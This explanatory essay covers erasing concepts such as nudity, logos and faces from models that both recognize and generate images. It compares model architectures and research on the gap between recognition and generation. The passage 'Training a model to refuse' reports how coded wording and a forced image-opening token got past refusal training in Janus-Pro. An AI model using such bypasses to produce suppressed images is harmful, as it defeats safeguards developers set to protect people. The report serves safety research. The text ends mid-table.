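# Erasing concepts from models that both understand and generate images

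## How one model both recognizes and generates images

A unified multimodal model takes in and produces both text and images. It can name the objects in a photograph, caption it or answer questions about it (recognition), and it can produce a picture from a sentence (generation). Previously, a vision-language model handled recognition and a separate diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, handled generation. In a unified model, the two functions share some or all of the weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model does. Since 2023, developers have known how to train an image generator to stop producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, but shared weights complicate this safety technique. Whether it can work on a unified model without removing the model's ability to recognize the concept depends partly on which weights each function uses.

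The survey *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models* (2025) describes a typical unified model as having encoders that turn each kind of input into vectors, a backbone that combines them, and decoders that produce text or pixels. The backbone is usually a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and in several designs it was originally a language model. Designs differ in how many of these components recognition and generation share. According to *What Generation Knows* (2026), early unified models often used one dense backbone with a shared visual representation. Later models increasingly gave each function its own visual pathway, because recognition relies on high-level meaning while generation needs fine visual detail.

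This section uses a photograph of a Coca-Cola can as an example to show how each design recognizes and generates images. In *OBLIVIATE*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) trained a unified model to stop generating certain concepts, including Coca-Cola.

### Chameleon, Liquid and Emu3: one backbone for everything

These three models process images much as a language model processes text. In a language model, a tokenizer splits text into pieces, called tokens, and gives each one an ID number from a fixed vocabulary. For images, a small separate network encodes the image as a grid and replaces each cell with the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of learned patch patterns. These entries are called visual tokens. A matching decoder turns a full sequence of visual tokens back into pixels, with some loss of detail.

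In *Liquid*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) used the image tokenizer from Chameleon, an earlier model trained from scratch on mixed text and images. The tokenizer turns a 512 × 512 picture into a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 visual tokens, drawn from a codebook of 8,192. Their backbone was an existing language model, Gemma 7B, which has a vocabulary of 256,000 text tokens. They added 8,192 entries to Gemma's input table and 8,192 outputs to its prediction head, and changed nothing else in its structure.

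To recognize the can, Liquid's tokenizer converts the photograph into 1,024 IDs and the input table turns each ID into a vector. Those vectors pass through the backbone together with the words of the question, and the backbone predicts the answer one text token at a time. To generate the can, the prompt goes in as text tokens, a marker opens the image, and the same backbone predicts 1,024 visual tokens in sequence, which the tokenizer's decoder converts to pixels. If c is the text prompt and x = (x₁, …, x_N) the sequence of visual tokens, the model assigns the picture the probability

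$$p(x\mid c)=p(x_1\mid c)\cdot p(x_2\mid x_1,c)\cdots p(x_N\mid x_{<N},c).$$

Every factor has the form p(x_k | x_<k, c), where x_<k is all the visual tokens before position k. The probability of the whole picture is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens already in place. At every step the model assigns a probability to each codebook entry, the sampler picks one, and that choice becomes part of the input for the next step. The can takes shape over many tokens, and a good share of the 1,024 tokens will depict the table and the wall behind it.

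The training data also link the two functions. Wu and colleagues trained on 30 million text-only examples and 30 million caption-image pairs. The caption usually came first, but in 20% of the pairs they put the image first, so the model had to produce the caption. The same backbone weights therefore learned to produce the patches from "Coca-Cola" and the name from the patches.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the two functions help each other. Their baseline used 10 million examples each of text, generation and recognition. Adding 10 million more generation examples raised accuracy on VQAv2, a test of questions about images, from 60.7 to 64.5. Adding 10 million more recognition examples instead raised a score for how well generated pictures match their prompts from 0.60 to 0.66. Some of this may be the effect of more training, since both enlarged runs used 40 million examples and the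 baseline used 30 million. Even if the two functions do help each other, training one away would not necessarily remove the other. Still, the result should make developers wary of editing this backbone for one function only.

*Emu3* (2024) describes a model with the same design at a different scale. It is an 8-billion-parameter transformer, trained from scratch, that represents each 512 × 512 image as 4,096 visual tokens drawn from a codebook of 32,768. After shared pretraining, its developers trained separate versions for generation and recognition. For generation, they computed the training error on visual tokens alone, and for recognition, they ignored the error on those tokens. This produced two sets of weights, Emu3-Gen and Emu3-Chat. Shakibania and colleagues ran their Emu3 erasure experiments on Emu3-Gen, which left Emu3-Chat unchanged. If Emu3-Chat could still recognize a Coca-Cola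 can afterward, that would be no evidence that a single set of weights can lose the ability to generate a concept and still recognize it.

### Janus-Pro: separate encoders, one language model

DeepSeek's Janus-Pro uses the same backbone for recognition and generation, but separate components before and after it. The reason, according to Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), is that the two tasks need different representations of an image, and using a single encoder for both often makes recognition worse.

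To recognize the can, Janus-Pro passes the photograph through SigLIP, an encoder that represents an image's meaning in a form aligned with language. A small two-layer network, the understanding adaptor, maps SigLIP's features into the input space of the language model, which then answers in text through its ordinary prediction head. SigLIP outputs a grid of continuous features, so recognition uses no codebook.

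Generation uses different input and output components from recognition. The language model receives the prompt as text, then predicts visual tokens from a codebook of 16,384 entries. Like Liquid, it uses next-token prediction, but it has an additional prediction head only for images. A separate generation adaptor feeds each predicted token back into the model. A 384 × 384 pixel image, with a downsampling factor of 16, requires 576 visual tokens.

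So the two functions share little besides the language model, which has 1.5 or 7 billion parameters depending on the version. Lyu, Wong and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding-in-Generation* that the two tasks can still conflict inside those shared weights. In the first stage of training, Chen and colleagues froze the language model and trained only the adaptors and the image head, and found that the model could already generate reasonable images from category names. This shows that a fair amount of image generation can be learned in the small parts outside the shared weights. It doesn't show where any particular concept is stored in the finished model, because the frozen language model still processed the names and later stages trained it too.

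### BAGEL: two experts with joint attention

BAGEL, from ByteDance, goes further and duplicates the backbone. In *Emerging Properties in Unified Multimodal Pretraining*, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) started from the language model Qwen2.5 and copied all of its trainable parameters to make two full-size transformers, an understanding expert and a generation expert. A fixed rule sends text tokens and image tokens from the recognition encoder to the understanding expert, and image tokens from a picture's pixel-level representation to the generation expert. The model has 14 billion parameters, of which 7 billion are active for any one token.

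The experts exchange information through self-attention, the operation by which each token in a transformer draws on the others. At every layer, the tokens from both experts enter one joint attention step. In this "shared self-attention", the experts share the operation and the tokens it runs over, but each expert has its own weights for preparing tokens.

To recognize the can, BAGEL encodes the photograph with SigLIP2, a successor of Janus-Pro's encoder. The understanding expert then processes the encoded photograph and the question, and predicts the answer token by token. When BAGEL generates an image, the understanding expert processes the prompt. The image starts as random noise in the compressed space of an autoencoder (a pair of networks that shrink an image to a small grid of numbers and restore it), and the generation expert refines this noise while attending to the prompt. BAGEL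 doesn't use a codebook or generate the image in left-to-right order.

The model refines images by flow matching. During training, the developers blend a real image with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learns to predict a velocity, which is the direction and rate at which the blend should change to become the image. To generate an image, the network starts from pure noise and follows its predicted velocities in small steps. BAGEL uses a variant called rectified flow, which trains the network to follow straight paths between noise and data as closely as possible (Liu and Gong, 2022, *Flow Straight and Fast*).

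Deng and colleagues justified the duplication with an experiment on a smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared a dense backbone, a version that duplicated only the feed-forward layers, and the full duplication. The full duplication had the lowest error, and its advantage was largest on generation. They suggested that the two objectives may pull a model toward different regions of its parameter space. This is in tension with the mutual gains reported in Liquid, but the results don't strictly contradict each other, because Liquid varied the data while Deng and colleagues varied the architecture, and their duplicated model had about twice the parameters of the dense one. Neither experiment tested the effect of removing anything from a model.

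### Which weights each function uses

The table lists the parts involved in each function, as inferred from the published architectures. It does not show where a given concept is stored.

| Model | Used for recognition | Used for generation | Used for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon, Liquid | Tokenizer's encoder, backbone, text outputs | Backbone, visual-token outputs, tokenizer's decoder | Backbone and input embeddings |
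| Emu3 | As Liquid, in the Emu3-Chat weights | As Liquid, in the Emu3-Gen weights | The backbone in pretraining; separate copies afterwards |
| Janus-Pro | SigLIP encoder, understanding adaptor, language model, text head | Language model, generation adaptor, image head, tokenizer's decoder | Language model |
| BAGEL | SigLIP2 encoder, understanding expert | Understanding expert (for the prompt), generation expert, autoencoder | Understanding expert |

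The table's description of BAGEL is accurate for a plain question about an uploaded photograph. But in a conversation that already contains an image, later text may attend to that image's pixel-level tokens, which have passed through the generation expert.

GPT-4o, the best-known commercial case, has no row because OpenAI has not published enough to fill one in. At launch in March 2025, OpenAI (2025) described 4o image generation as an autoregressive model (it builds its output piece by piece, each conditional on the last), unlike the diffusion model DALL·E, and as natively embedded within ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) places it "deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), adds that the company trained on the joint distribution of online images and text. These statements do not specify which weights serve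 both functions, what form the image tokens take, or what turns them into pixels. The launch post also includes a sample image of a whiteboard, with a diagram that runs from tokens through a transformer and a diffusion step to pixels. The diagram's words came from the image's prompt, and OpenAI did not present them as a description of the product, though people sometimes cite them as one. Deng and colleagues, who set out to match GPT-4o, called its techniques undisclosed. Outside researchers can't run weight-editing experiments on GPT-4o, and OpenAI has since released newer image models, with a system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 dated September 2026.

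### Concept erasure as it began

Concept erasure means changing a trained model's weights so that it no longer generates a chosen concept but otherwise works as before. Later work keeps returning to Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), a method that Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). They wanted an alternative to two unsatisfactory safeguards. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a filter for explicit images, but anyone with the code could switch it off. For version 2.0, its makers retrained the model on filtered data, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. On a benchmark of 4,703 prompts, the new model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

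A diffusion model generates by removing noise. It starts from random noise, predicts at each step which part of the current state is noise, subtracts some of it, and repeats until a picture remains. ESD exploits the fact that such a model can make this prediction in two ways. The conditional prediction, ε(c), takes the prompt c into account. The unconditional prediction, ε(∅), comes from the same network with an empty prompt. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), the origin of the idea, one network learns both, with a null token in place of the condition for the unconditional case. The difference ε(c) − ε(∅) then isolates what the prompt contributes. Ordinary image generation exaggerates that contribution, with a scale α greater than 1:

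$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(\varnothing)+\alpha\,[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)].$$

This is classifier-free guidance, and it makes pictures follow their prompts more closely. The older diffusion models use it, and Deng and colleagues randomly dropped text and image tokens from BAGEL's training inputs so that BAGEL could use it too.

ESD reverses the sign. Gandikota and colleagues wanted a model in which a picture becomes less likely the more strongly the original model would associate it with c. They wrote this as the original probability of the picture divided by P(c | x) to the power η, where η sets the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule turns the gradient of that expression's logarithm into a combination of conditional and unconditional terms, and noise predictions can stand in for those terms. The result is the erasure target:

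$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon(\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon(c)-\epsilon(\varnothing)].$$

With η = 1 the target lies exactly as far from the unconditional prediction as the conditional one does, in the opposite direction.

Training uses two copies of the model that start with identical weights. One copy, the teacher, stays frozen and supplies the target, and the other, the student, is trained to match it. The student first produces a half-finished picture from a prompt such as "Coca-Cola can". The teacher then makes its two predictions for that picture, and a squared-error loss moves the student's conditional prediction toward the target. Gandikota and colleagues ran this for 1,000 updates with one example at a time. They needed no training images, because what the teacher had already learned about the concept was enough to compute a target that steers the student away from it. *FlowErase-RL*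 (2026), a paper on erasure in flow-matching models, still includes ESD among its baselines.

### Why the recipe does not carry over unchanged

Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoising network called a U-Net, and an image decoder. ESD trains only the U-Net. The text encoder turns "Coca-Cola" into the same vectors after erasure as before, and those vectors reach the U-Net only through its cross-attention layers, which Gandikota and colleagues call a gateway to the prompt. They could use that gateway as a control. When they trained just the cross-attention layers against Van Gogh's style, the style vanished where the prompt named him and other artists' styles survived largely intact. When they trained the remaining layers, traces of his style disappeared from other artists' pictures as well. (The first variant goes by ESD-x, the other by ESD-u.)

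Such a clean division assumes that language is handled by a separate encoder, outside the weights being edited. In Liquid, the same backbone processes the prompt, produces the visual tokens, and holds what the model can say about Coca-Cola, so an update meant to change its images can also disrupt its text. A unified model can also make erasure harder because it does far more with a prompt than a text encoder does. A concept can appear in an image even if the prompt never names it. In one of BAGEL's published examples, the user asks for a statue surrounded by the national flower of the country that invented sushi, and BAGEL first writes out that this means cherry blossoms, then generates them.

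Some newer systems keep the old separation. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) classes Qwen-Image and a few others as shallow fusion. In these systems, a vision-language model computes a representation of the prompt and passes it to a separate diffusion transformer, which generates the image. A developer could edit that diffusion transformer much as Gandikota and colleagues edited the U-Net.

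ESD was also designed for models that only generate images. A U-Net cannot answer questions about photographs, so Gandikota and colleagues only had to look for side effects in other generated images. In Liquid and Janus-Pro, any update to the backbone also changes weights used for recognition. With BAGEL, a developer could in principle avoid this by training only the generation expert, which would leave the weights used to answer ordinary questions about photographs unchanged. Liquid, Emu3 and Janus-Pro also predict probabilities over visual tokens, whereas Stable Diffusion predicts noise. Shakibania and colleagues found that a direct translation of ESD's formula ruined Liquid's image generation before it removed the concept.

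The usual measures of image quality were developed for older image generators. Fréchet inception distance (FID) uses a pretrained image classifier to encode generated and real images, then compares the statistics of the two sets; lower is better. CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt according to CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions; higher is better. On a standard set of captions, *Emu3* reports an FID of 12.8 for Emu3 and 26.74 for Chameleon, and a CLIP score of 0.313 for Emu3 and 0.302 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both measures assess only the images a model generates, so a unified model could lose all ability to name a Coca-Cola can in a photograph without necessarily changing either score.

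## What to remove, what to keep, and whether the two can be separated

The instruction "erase Coca-Cola" is incomplete for a unified model, which may be able to draw the can when a prompt names it, draw it when a prompt only describes it, identify it in a photograph, and discuss the company in writing. A developer who has received a trademark complaint needs the model to stop drawing the can, but has no reason to stop it from reading a label in a user's photograph. The developer therefore needs to write down which abilities to remove and which to keep before choosing a method.

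### Four abilities

For any one concept, four abilities need separate decisions and separate tests:

- Generation from a name: "a can of Coca-Cola on a table" produces the branded can.
- Generation from a description: "a red soda can with flowing white script" produces the same can, although the prompt never names the brand.
- Recognition: given a photograph of the can, the model names the brand or answers questions about it.
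- Text knowledge: with no picture involved, the model can say what the logo looks like or what the company sells.

The two kinds of generation belong apart because training can break the link between a word and a picture while leaving the model able to produce the picture. (An uploaded image can also carry the concept, for example when a user asks for the can in a photograph to appear on a billboard.)

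Researchers who make vision-language models forget unsafe content already separate the channels in a similar way. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) describes three matched versions of the same examples, with the image alone, the text alone, and both together, to find out which the forgetting depends on. The models tested, LLaVA-1.5-7B and InternVL3-8B, take in images but do not produce them, so the experiments did not address how to remove generation while keeping recognition.

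### Three concepts that need different choices

| Concept | Generation from a name | Generation from a description | Recognition | Text knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | Remove | Remove | Keep, for moderation | Keep |
| A brand's logo | Remove | Remove | Keep | Keep |
| A private person's face | Remove | Remove | Probably remove | Perhaps remove |

A platform that refuses to generate nude images may use the same model to screen the images its users upload. If erasure also damages recognition, the filter will let through nude images it should catch. The usual way of building training data can make this worse. *Words Before Pixels*, for example, puts unsafe examples in the set to forget and safe examples in the set to retain. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but a moderation tool also needs unsafe images with correct labels in the retained set. The model should also keep its text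 knowledge of nudity, since people ask about medicine and art history.

The hard part of erasing a logo is deciding where the concept ends. The developer wants to stop the model from generating one particular mark, but users can legitimately ask for a red can with white lettering, and there is no clear line between prompts that describe the Coca-Cola logo and prompts for any red can. The model should still recognize the brand and know who makes it, since product search and descriptions for blind users depend on brand recognition.

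A private person might reasonably object to all four abilities. If a model can no longer draw her but still names her in a stranger's photograph, only part of her problem is solved. *AUVIC* (2025), a method for making multimodal language models forget a visual concept, addresses recognition. It puts the target's name before every training query and alters the training images to emphasize the target, which gives the optimizer a stronger signal about what to forget. The model should lose the connection between her features and her identity, but it should still notice that a photograph contains a face and be able to draw brown eyes and glasses. It is less clear whether the model should also lose its text knowledge of her, because some facts about her may be part of the public record.

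### The aim as a constrained problem

Let θ₀ be the original weights and θ the edited ones. For a concept c, let Q_c be a collection of requests that could produce it, including names and descriptions, and let D_c be a classifier that reports whether an image contains it. The amount of generation left after editing is

$$G_c(\theta)=\frac{1}{|Q_c|}\sum_{q\in Q_c}\Pr_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[D_c(x)=1\big].$$

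This is the concept detection rate, averaged over the requests: for each request q, the probability that an image x from the edited model sets off the classifier. Let R_c be the model's accuracy at recognizing c, measured on pictures that contain it and on similar pictures that don't. (Without the second group, a model could score perfectly by calling every can Coca-Cola.) Let A be general ability, covering other concepts in both functions. The aim is then

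$$\min_\theta\; G_c(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad R_c(\theta_0)-R_c(\theta)\le\delta_R,\qquad A(\theta_0)-A(\theta)\le\delta_A,$$

where δ_R and δ_A are the largest losses the developer will accept. For nudity and the logo, one more bound of the same form protects text knowledge. For the private face, the bound on R_c disappears, and recognition joins generation among the quantities to minimize.

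Without the bound on A, a model that outputs only noise would reach zero and count as a perfect erasure. Without the bound on R_c, a model that can no longer recognize Coca-Cola but otherwise works normally would also count as one.

Even a strict bound on A is unlikely to protect recognition of Coca-Cola, because that recognition is a tiny part of a model's general ability. Suppose a benchmark has 5,000 questions about images and five of them concern Coca-Cola. If a model loses the ability to answer those five, its score drops by 0.1 percentage points, which is well within any tolerance a developer is likely to set, but the loss measured by R_c would be total.

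Definitions of unlearning for image generators have the same gap. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) defines a successful algorithm as one that takes a model and some target content and returns a model that no longer generates the target but preserves everything outside it. Neither requirement covers recognizing the target, so a unified model could lose that ability completely and still satisfy the definition.

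### Can any model satisfy all the bounds?

A developer with enough storage can remove a concept from generation and keep it for recognition by using the original weights for questions about images and an edited copy for generation. Each request goes to the right copy, so recognition loses nothing. Emu3 already has separate weights for generation and recognition, and BAGEL comes close to this arrangement for plain questions about photographs.

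Separation is harder when generation and recognition use the same weights, as they do in Liquid's backbone and Janus-Pro's language model. *EAR* (2025), an erasure method for Janus-Pro, mainly fine-tunes the language model's self-attention weights (the query, key and value projections), which recognition also uses.

A model can behave differently when understanding and generating images even if both use the same weights, because the two tasks give the network very different inputs and a large network can learn a different response to each. Researchers have measured whether the two abilities are separate in existing models, though mostly for reasons unrelated to erasure.

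### Drawing a poster without being able to describe it

Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, looked for things that a model can draw from memory but can't put into words. They asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe the same posters in writing, also from memory. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a checklist for each poster and graded the results, and the researchers checked and corrected the checklists by hand.

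The generated posters failed about 6% of the requirements, and the written descriptions failed 45%. For *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*, the image met 16 of 17 requirements and the text met 10. The text describes Harry holding a lit wand instead of the poster's sword, and it adds Dumbledore, Snape, Draco Malfoy and a phoenix, none of which are on the poster. Telling the model to visualize the poster before describing it didn't fix the problem.

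The 6% comes from a favorable selection of models and images. Aerni and colleagues dropped Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and two Grok models because they could not reproduce any of the posters, and when ChatGPT offered several images, they kept the most accurate one. This is fair for their purpose, since the effect can only appear in models that can reproduce the posters. The more serious limitation is that nobody outside OpenAI knows which weights produced the images and which produced the text.

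Their experiments on open models remove that uncertainty. The researchers trained only the language-model backbone of two unified models, Janus-Pro (7 billion parameters) and Harmon (1.5 billion), and froze everything else, so whatever the models learned had to be in weights that text and images share. The training set was 600 synthetic portraits, one for every combination of four eye colors, six hair colors, five hairstyles and five accessories, each with an invented person's name. After training, both models drew the right features when given a name. But when the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about the same people, the models' accuracy was only about a third of their accuracy in images, barely above the 20% expected from guessing.

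To test whether the models had merely memorized pictures, Aerni and colleagues gave nonsense names to shapes, colors, patterns and positions, and combined these in 840 simple images. They trained the models on 80% of the combinations and tested them on the rest. The models drew unseen combinations accurately, so they must have learned what the words meant visually. Yet Janus-Pro, which put shapes in the correct corner about 97% of the time, did worse than chance when asked in words which corner a nonsense name referred to.

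Of the four abilities, these experiments compare generation from a name with text knowledge. They do not test recognition, because nobody showed the models one of the portraits and asked whose face it was. The training also ran only from names to pictures. Aerni and colleagues compare the effect to the reversal curse, in which a language model trained on "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". So the models failed to acquire the written knowledge as a by-product of learning to draw, rather than acquiring it and then losing it.

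That still matters a great deal when the concept is a private person's face, because poor answers to text questions are weak evidence that a concept is gone. If an auditor asked Janus-Pro in words what one of these invented people looks like, its near-random answers would suggest that it had no information about her, even though it could draw her portrait on request.

### Training a model to refuse

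In the same paper's safety experiment, Aerni and colleagues tested what happens when a developer suppresses a concept through text. They used feet as a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. They first trained Janus-Pro on 50 photographs of feet, mixed with ordinary images, to associate feet with "secondary balance units", an expression that returned fewer than ten Google results. This imitates the coded terms used on some online forums. They then trained the model to refuse 110 prompts that asked for feet in ordinary or deliberately misspelled words, and to accept 110 harmless prompts. The refusal training left out the coded expression because the developer in this scenario doesn't know about it.

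The resulting models refused 89% of requests that used the ordinary word and 24% of requests that used the rare expression. They never refused harmless requests. The 24% is an average over three training runs. Two of the models never refused the rare expression, so the third must have refused it about 72% of the time. The refusal partly carried over in that run, but a developer who didn't know the expression could not have told which kind of model they had.

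Aerni and colleagues also bypassed the decision to refuse. They inserted the marker that opens an image at the start of the model's reply, which forced it to continue with visual tokens, and it still produced recognizable feet. This is unsurprising, because the loss in refusal training covered the wording of the reply and, for accepted requests, the opening marker, but not the visual tokens. The training therefore taught the model when to start an image, but not to change what the image would contain.

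The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about refusals and any other attempt to remove an image by changing the words around it. It didn't test concept erasure, which would change the predictions of visual tokens, but it does show how much the choice of requests in Q_c matters. A developer who tested only the ordinary wording would see the model begin an image 11% of the time and miss the 76% rate with the rare wording. General scores didn't reveal the difference. On GenEval, a benchmark of how well images match simple prompts, the original Janus-Pro scored 0.738 and the refusal-trained models averaged 0.732.

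### How far generation lags behind recognition

Text knowledge can be separated from generation, but erasing a concept from a unified model requires separating recognition from generation. *Turning Internal Gap into Self-Improvement* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between recognition and generation in six unified models. Each model generated an image from a prompt and then judged whether the image matched the prompt. A model's "non-unification score" is the share of its own images that it judged not to match.

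The prompts ranged from single objects to cases that require some scientific knowledge, such as a block of ice at 60 °C. The model VILA-U had the highest score, rejecting 58.47% of its own images on one set of tasks. Janus-Pro rejected an average of 26% across six categories of a standard benchmark, with category rates from 2% to 43%.

When a model rejects an image, either the image is bad or the model has misjudged it. To find out which, Han and colleagues used a much larger vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to check the rejected images. Its judgments matched more than half of the rejections on most tasks, and they concluded that weak generation was the main cause. On the biology prompts, however, Qwen's judgments matched almost none of the rejections by Janus-Pro and VILA-U, so those models seem to have misjudged acceptable images. Qwen is less reliable on difficult prompts, where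 its results differed from those of human checkers by about 20 percentage points.

The score can also mislead in the other direction, because a model that approves every image gets a perfect zero. Show-o, one of the smaller unified models, rejected only about 1% of its own images on the same benchmark, which makes its two functions appear to agree almost perfectly.

Wang, Zekas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, give reason to doubt that. They took 2,000 photographs and broke each one down into individual facts about its objects, their attributes and their relations, more than 31,000 facts in total. From the same facts they wrote a prompt describing the whole scene and a set of questions about the original photograph. Each fact f then has a generation score g_f, for whether it shows up in the generated image, and a recognition score u_f, for whether the model answers the question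 about it correctly. Both run from 0 to 1. Agreement between the functions is the average of

$$1-|g_f-u_f|$$

over all the facts that have both scores.

| Model | Generation | Recognition | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.060 | 0.503 | 0.509 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 0.499 | 0.681 | 0.573 |
| BLIP3-o-8B | 0.545 | 0.692 | 0.598 |
| BAGEL-7B | 0.725 | 0.724 | 0.675 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.795 | 0.740 | 0.706 |

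Show-o, which had one of the smallest gaps in the study by Han and colleagues, has the largest here. It almost always approved its own images, but with crowded scenes it failed to draw most of what the prompts described. Han and colleagues list BAGEL among the models with larger gaps, but here its two averages are practically equal. Some of these differences come from the prompts, which in the later study list eight to ten objects on average. Still, they mean that a developer can't look up a single "generation gap" for a given model.

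For erasure, the agreement column is more informative than the averages. BAGEL's average scores for understanding and generation are almost the same, yet on a typical fact the two scores differ by about a third of the scale. Many things it recognizes in a photograph are missing from its own picture of the same scene, and the reverse also happens. Part of this difference must be noise from random image sampling and from errors in the software that converts images back into facts. Even so, this is the closest existing measurement to the comparison the constrained problem requires, because it covers both understanding and generation of the same fact.

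Wang and colleagues conclude that agreement depends on how closely training ties the two functions together, and that putting both in one architecture isn't enough. They base this partly on averages for three families of models, one of which contains a single model, so the ranking of families is weakly supported. There is better support for the claim that a shared architecture isn't enough. BAGEL keeps its two experts' weights separate and still has the highest agreement of the eight open models after accounting for accuracy. Because two functions can agree without sharing most of their weights, or share them and still disagree, we can't tell from behavior alone what an edit to those weights would do.

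### The case that the two functions move together

The best evidence against easy separation comes from the second half of the study by Han and colleagues. They tried to improve generation by fine-tuning Janus-Pro and Show-o on images the models themselves had rated as good. The training data covered only generation, and only the shared language model's weights changed. Janus-Pro's average generation score on the benchmark rose from 35.2 to 43.3.

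The fine-tuning also changed recognition. Janus-Pro's accuracy rose from 76.2 to 77.0 on MMBench and from 32.9 to 35.2 on MMMU, two broad tests of questions about images. It fell slightly, from 89.0 to 88.5, on POPE, which tests whether models claim to see objects that aren't there. These changes are small and mixed, but they show that training the shared weights on generation affects recognition, and erasure also trains those weights on generation.

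Han and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation, which suggests why erasure might cause damage. Take an image x₀ and a caption y₀, and let g(y) be the gradient of log p(x₀ | y), the direction in which to move the weights to make x₀ more likely given the caption y. Let v be the corresponding gradient for the training example, and η the step size. One step of training changes the log-probability of generating x₀ from y₀ by approximately

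$$\Delta_{\text{gen}}\approx\eta\;g(y_0)\cdot v,$$

and the log-probability of giving x₀ the caption y₀ by approximately

$$\Delta_{\text{rec}}\approx\eta\sum_{y\neq y_0}w(y\mid x_0)\,\big[g(y_0)-g(y)\big]\cdot v.$$

The weight w(y | x₀) is p(x₀ | y) divided by the sum of that probability over all captions. Both lines contain g(y₀) · v. When the training example closely resembles the pair (x₀, y₀), this term outweighs the others and the two changes have the same sign. A step that makes the model less likely to draw a picture for a caption then also makes it less likely to give the picture that caption. This is useful to Han and colleagues because their pictures were mismatched with the captions. But if the picture is a correct photograph of a Coca-Cola can, this is the side effect that the bound on R_c is meant to prevent.

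The weak point in this argument is its formula for recognition, which applies Bayes' rule to generation and assumes that all captions are equally likely beforehand. Nothing in these models forces captioning to be the reverse of generation in this way, and Janus-Pro represents images differently for the two tasks. Han and colleagues extend their conclusion to Janus-Pro on the basis of experiments, but those experiments used the similarity of prompts and images as a proxy for the gradient terms.

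Even in a model whose two functions were perfectly consistent, recognition could survive erasure, provided that erasure suppressed the picture under every caption and not just under its name. Suppose a certain photograph of the can has a relative probability of 10 under the caption "Coca-Cola can" and 1 under "red can", with no other captions in play. A model that obeyed Bayes' rule would label it Coca-Cola with probability 10/11, or 91%. If erasure cuts only the first number by a factor of 100, from 10 to 0.1, that probability drops to 0.1/1.1, or 9%, and the model would now label a branded can as a plain red one. If erasure cuts both numbers by a factor of 100, the probability stays at 91%. The prompt "Coca-Cola can" still has to produce something, however, and if it now produces plain cans, such a model would also become more likely to label a plain can as Coca-Cola. This is arithmetic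 on an idealized model, and no one has tested whether real ones behave this way.

Other evidence that the functions help each other is less informative about shared weights. In *Unlocking Aha Moments via Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2025) observe that the two abilities "remain largely independent" in current models. They trained Janus-Pro to draw an image, judge it and redraw it if necessary. They report that the model improved at both drawing and judging, but they rewarded it for accurate judgments as well as good images, so the improvement in judging may not have come from the drawing.

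Lyu and colleagues got BAGEL's two functions to cooperate without additional training. BAGEL generates an image, looks for errors in it, writes an editing instruction and applies it, then repeats the process up to a fixed limit. Four rounds worked best, and the method raised BAGEL's score on a benchmark of long prompts from 66.5 to 71.1. The functions communicate through words and finished images, as two separate models could, so the gain isn't evidence that they depend on the same weights. But it does mean that the model can still use recognition the developer deliberately preserved to guide generation.

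Future designs may make it harder to separate recognition from generation. *Twins* (2026) criticizes BAGEL for using one set of image features to recognize and a narrower set to generate, and proposes a single continuous representation for both. An erasure method that relies on the two functions having separate parts would have fewer such parts to target in a model like that.

### Why a gap is not the same as a clean cut

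The measured gaps suggest that a model can recognize a scene it can't draw, so recognition can exist without generation. This doesn't guarantee that erasure can produce the same state for another concept.

However, a large gap between understanding and generation could appear even if both rely on the same knowledge. A model can answer a question about a mirror from a few cues in a finished photograph, but to draw one it has to get the reflection right across hundreds of visual tokens. Both tasks might use the same internal representation of mirrors, with the drawing failing at some later stage. An edit that damaged that representation would then harm both abilities. Han and colleagues attribute most of the gap to weak generation, which fits shared and separate knowledge equally well.

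The concepts that developers want to erase also differ from the ones in the gap. If a model has never been able to draw a mirror properly, there is no such ability to remove. Coca-Cola is a target because the model draws it well, and the model probably learned to draw and recognize the can from the same captioned photographs. Liquid, for instance, learned to generate and understand images in the same training run.

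The results on invented faces are a little more encouraging, since they involve a concept that the model draws well. Training Janus-Pro to generate portraits from names left its written answers about those people close to chance. If training one ability has so little effect on another that shares its weights, removing the first might also have little effect on the second. But the model had no text knowledge of these people to lose, whereas erasure has to preserve recognition that already exists and may rely on the weights being changed. In the one experiment that tracked recognition during generation-only training, recognition changed.

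The separation between wordings that protected "secondary balance units" from the refusal training is a problem for developers, because other prompts can still produce the image. Erasure has to cover the wide range of prompts that lead to an image while preserving the model's ability to recognize it. Evidence that concepts are loosely connected inside a model suggests that preserving recognition may be easier than it would otherwise be, but covering all those prompts may be harder.

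## Choosing which weights to change

A developer can guarantee that erasing a concept won't affect recognition by editing only weights that recognition never uses. If the model doesn't use a weight to compute its answer about a photograph, changing that weight can't change the answer, so the developer doesn't need to test for it. Editing any other weight might affect recognition, so the developer has to train carefully and then measure the damage. Model designs differ greatly in how many weights recognition leaves unused.

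| Weights edited | Does a question about a photograph use them? | What the edit can change |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone of Liquid or Chameleon | Yes | Everything from the prompt to the visual tokens |
| Liquid's outputs for visual tokens | No, if they are separate from the input table | The final choice of each visual token |
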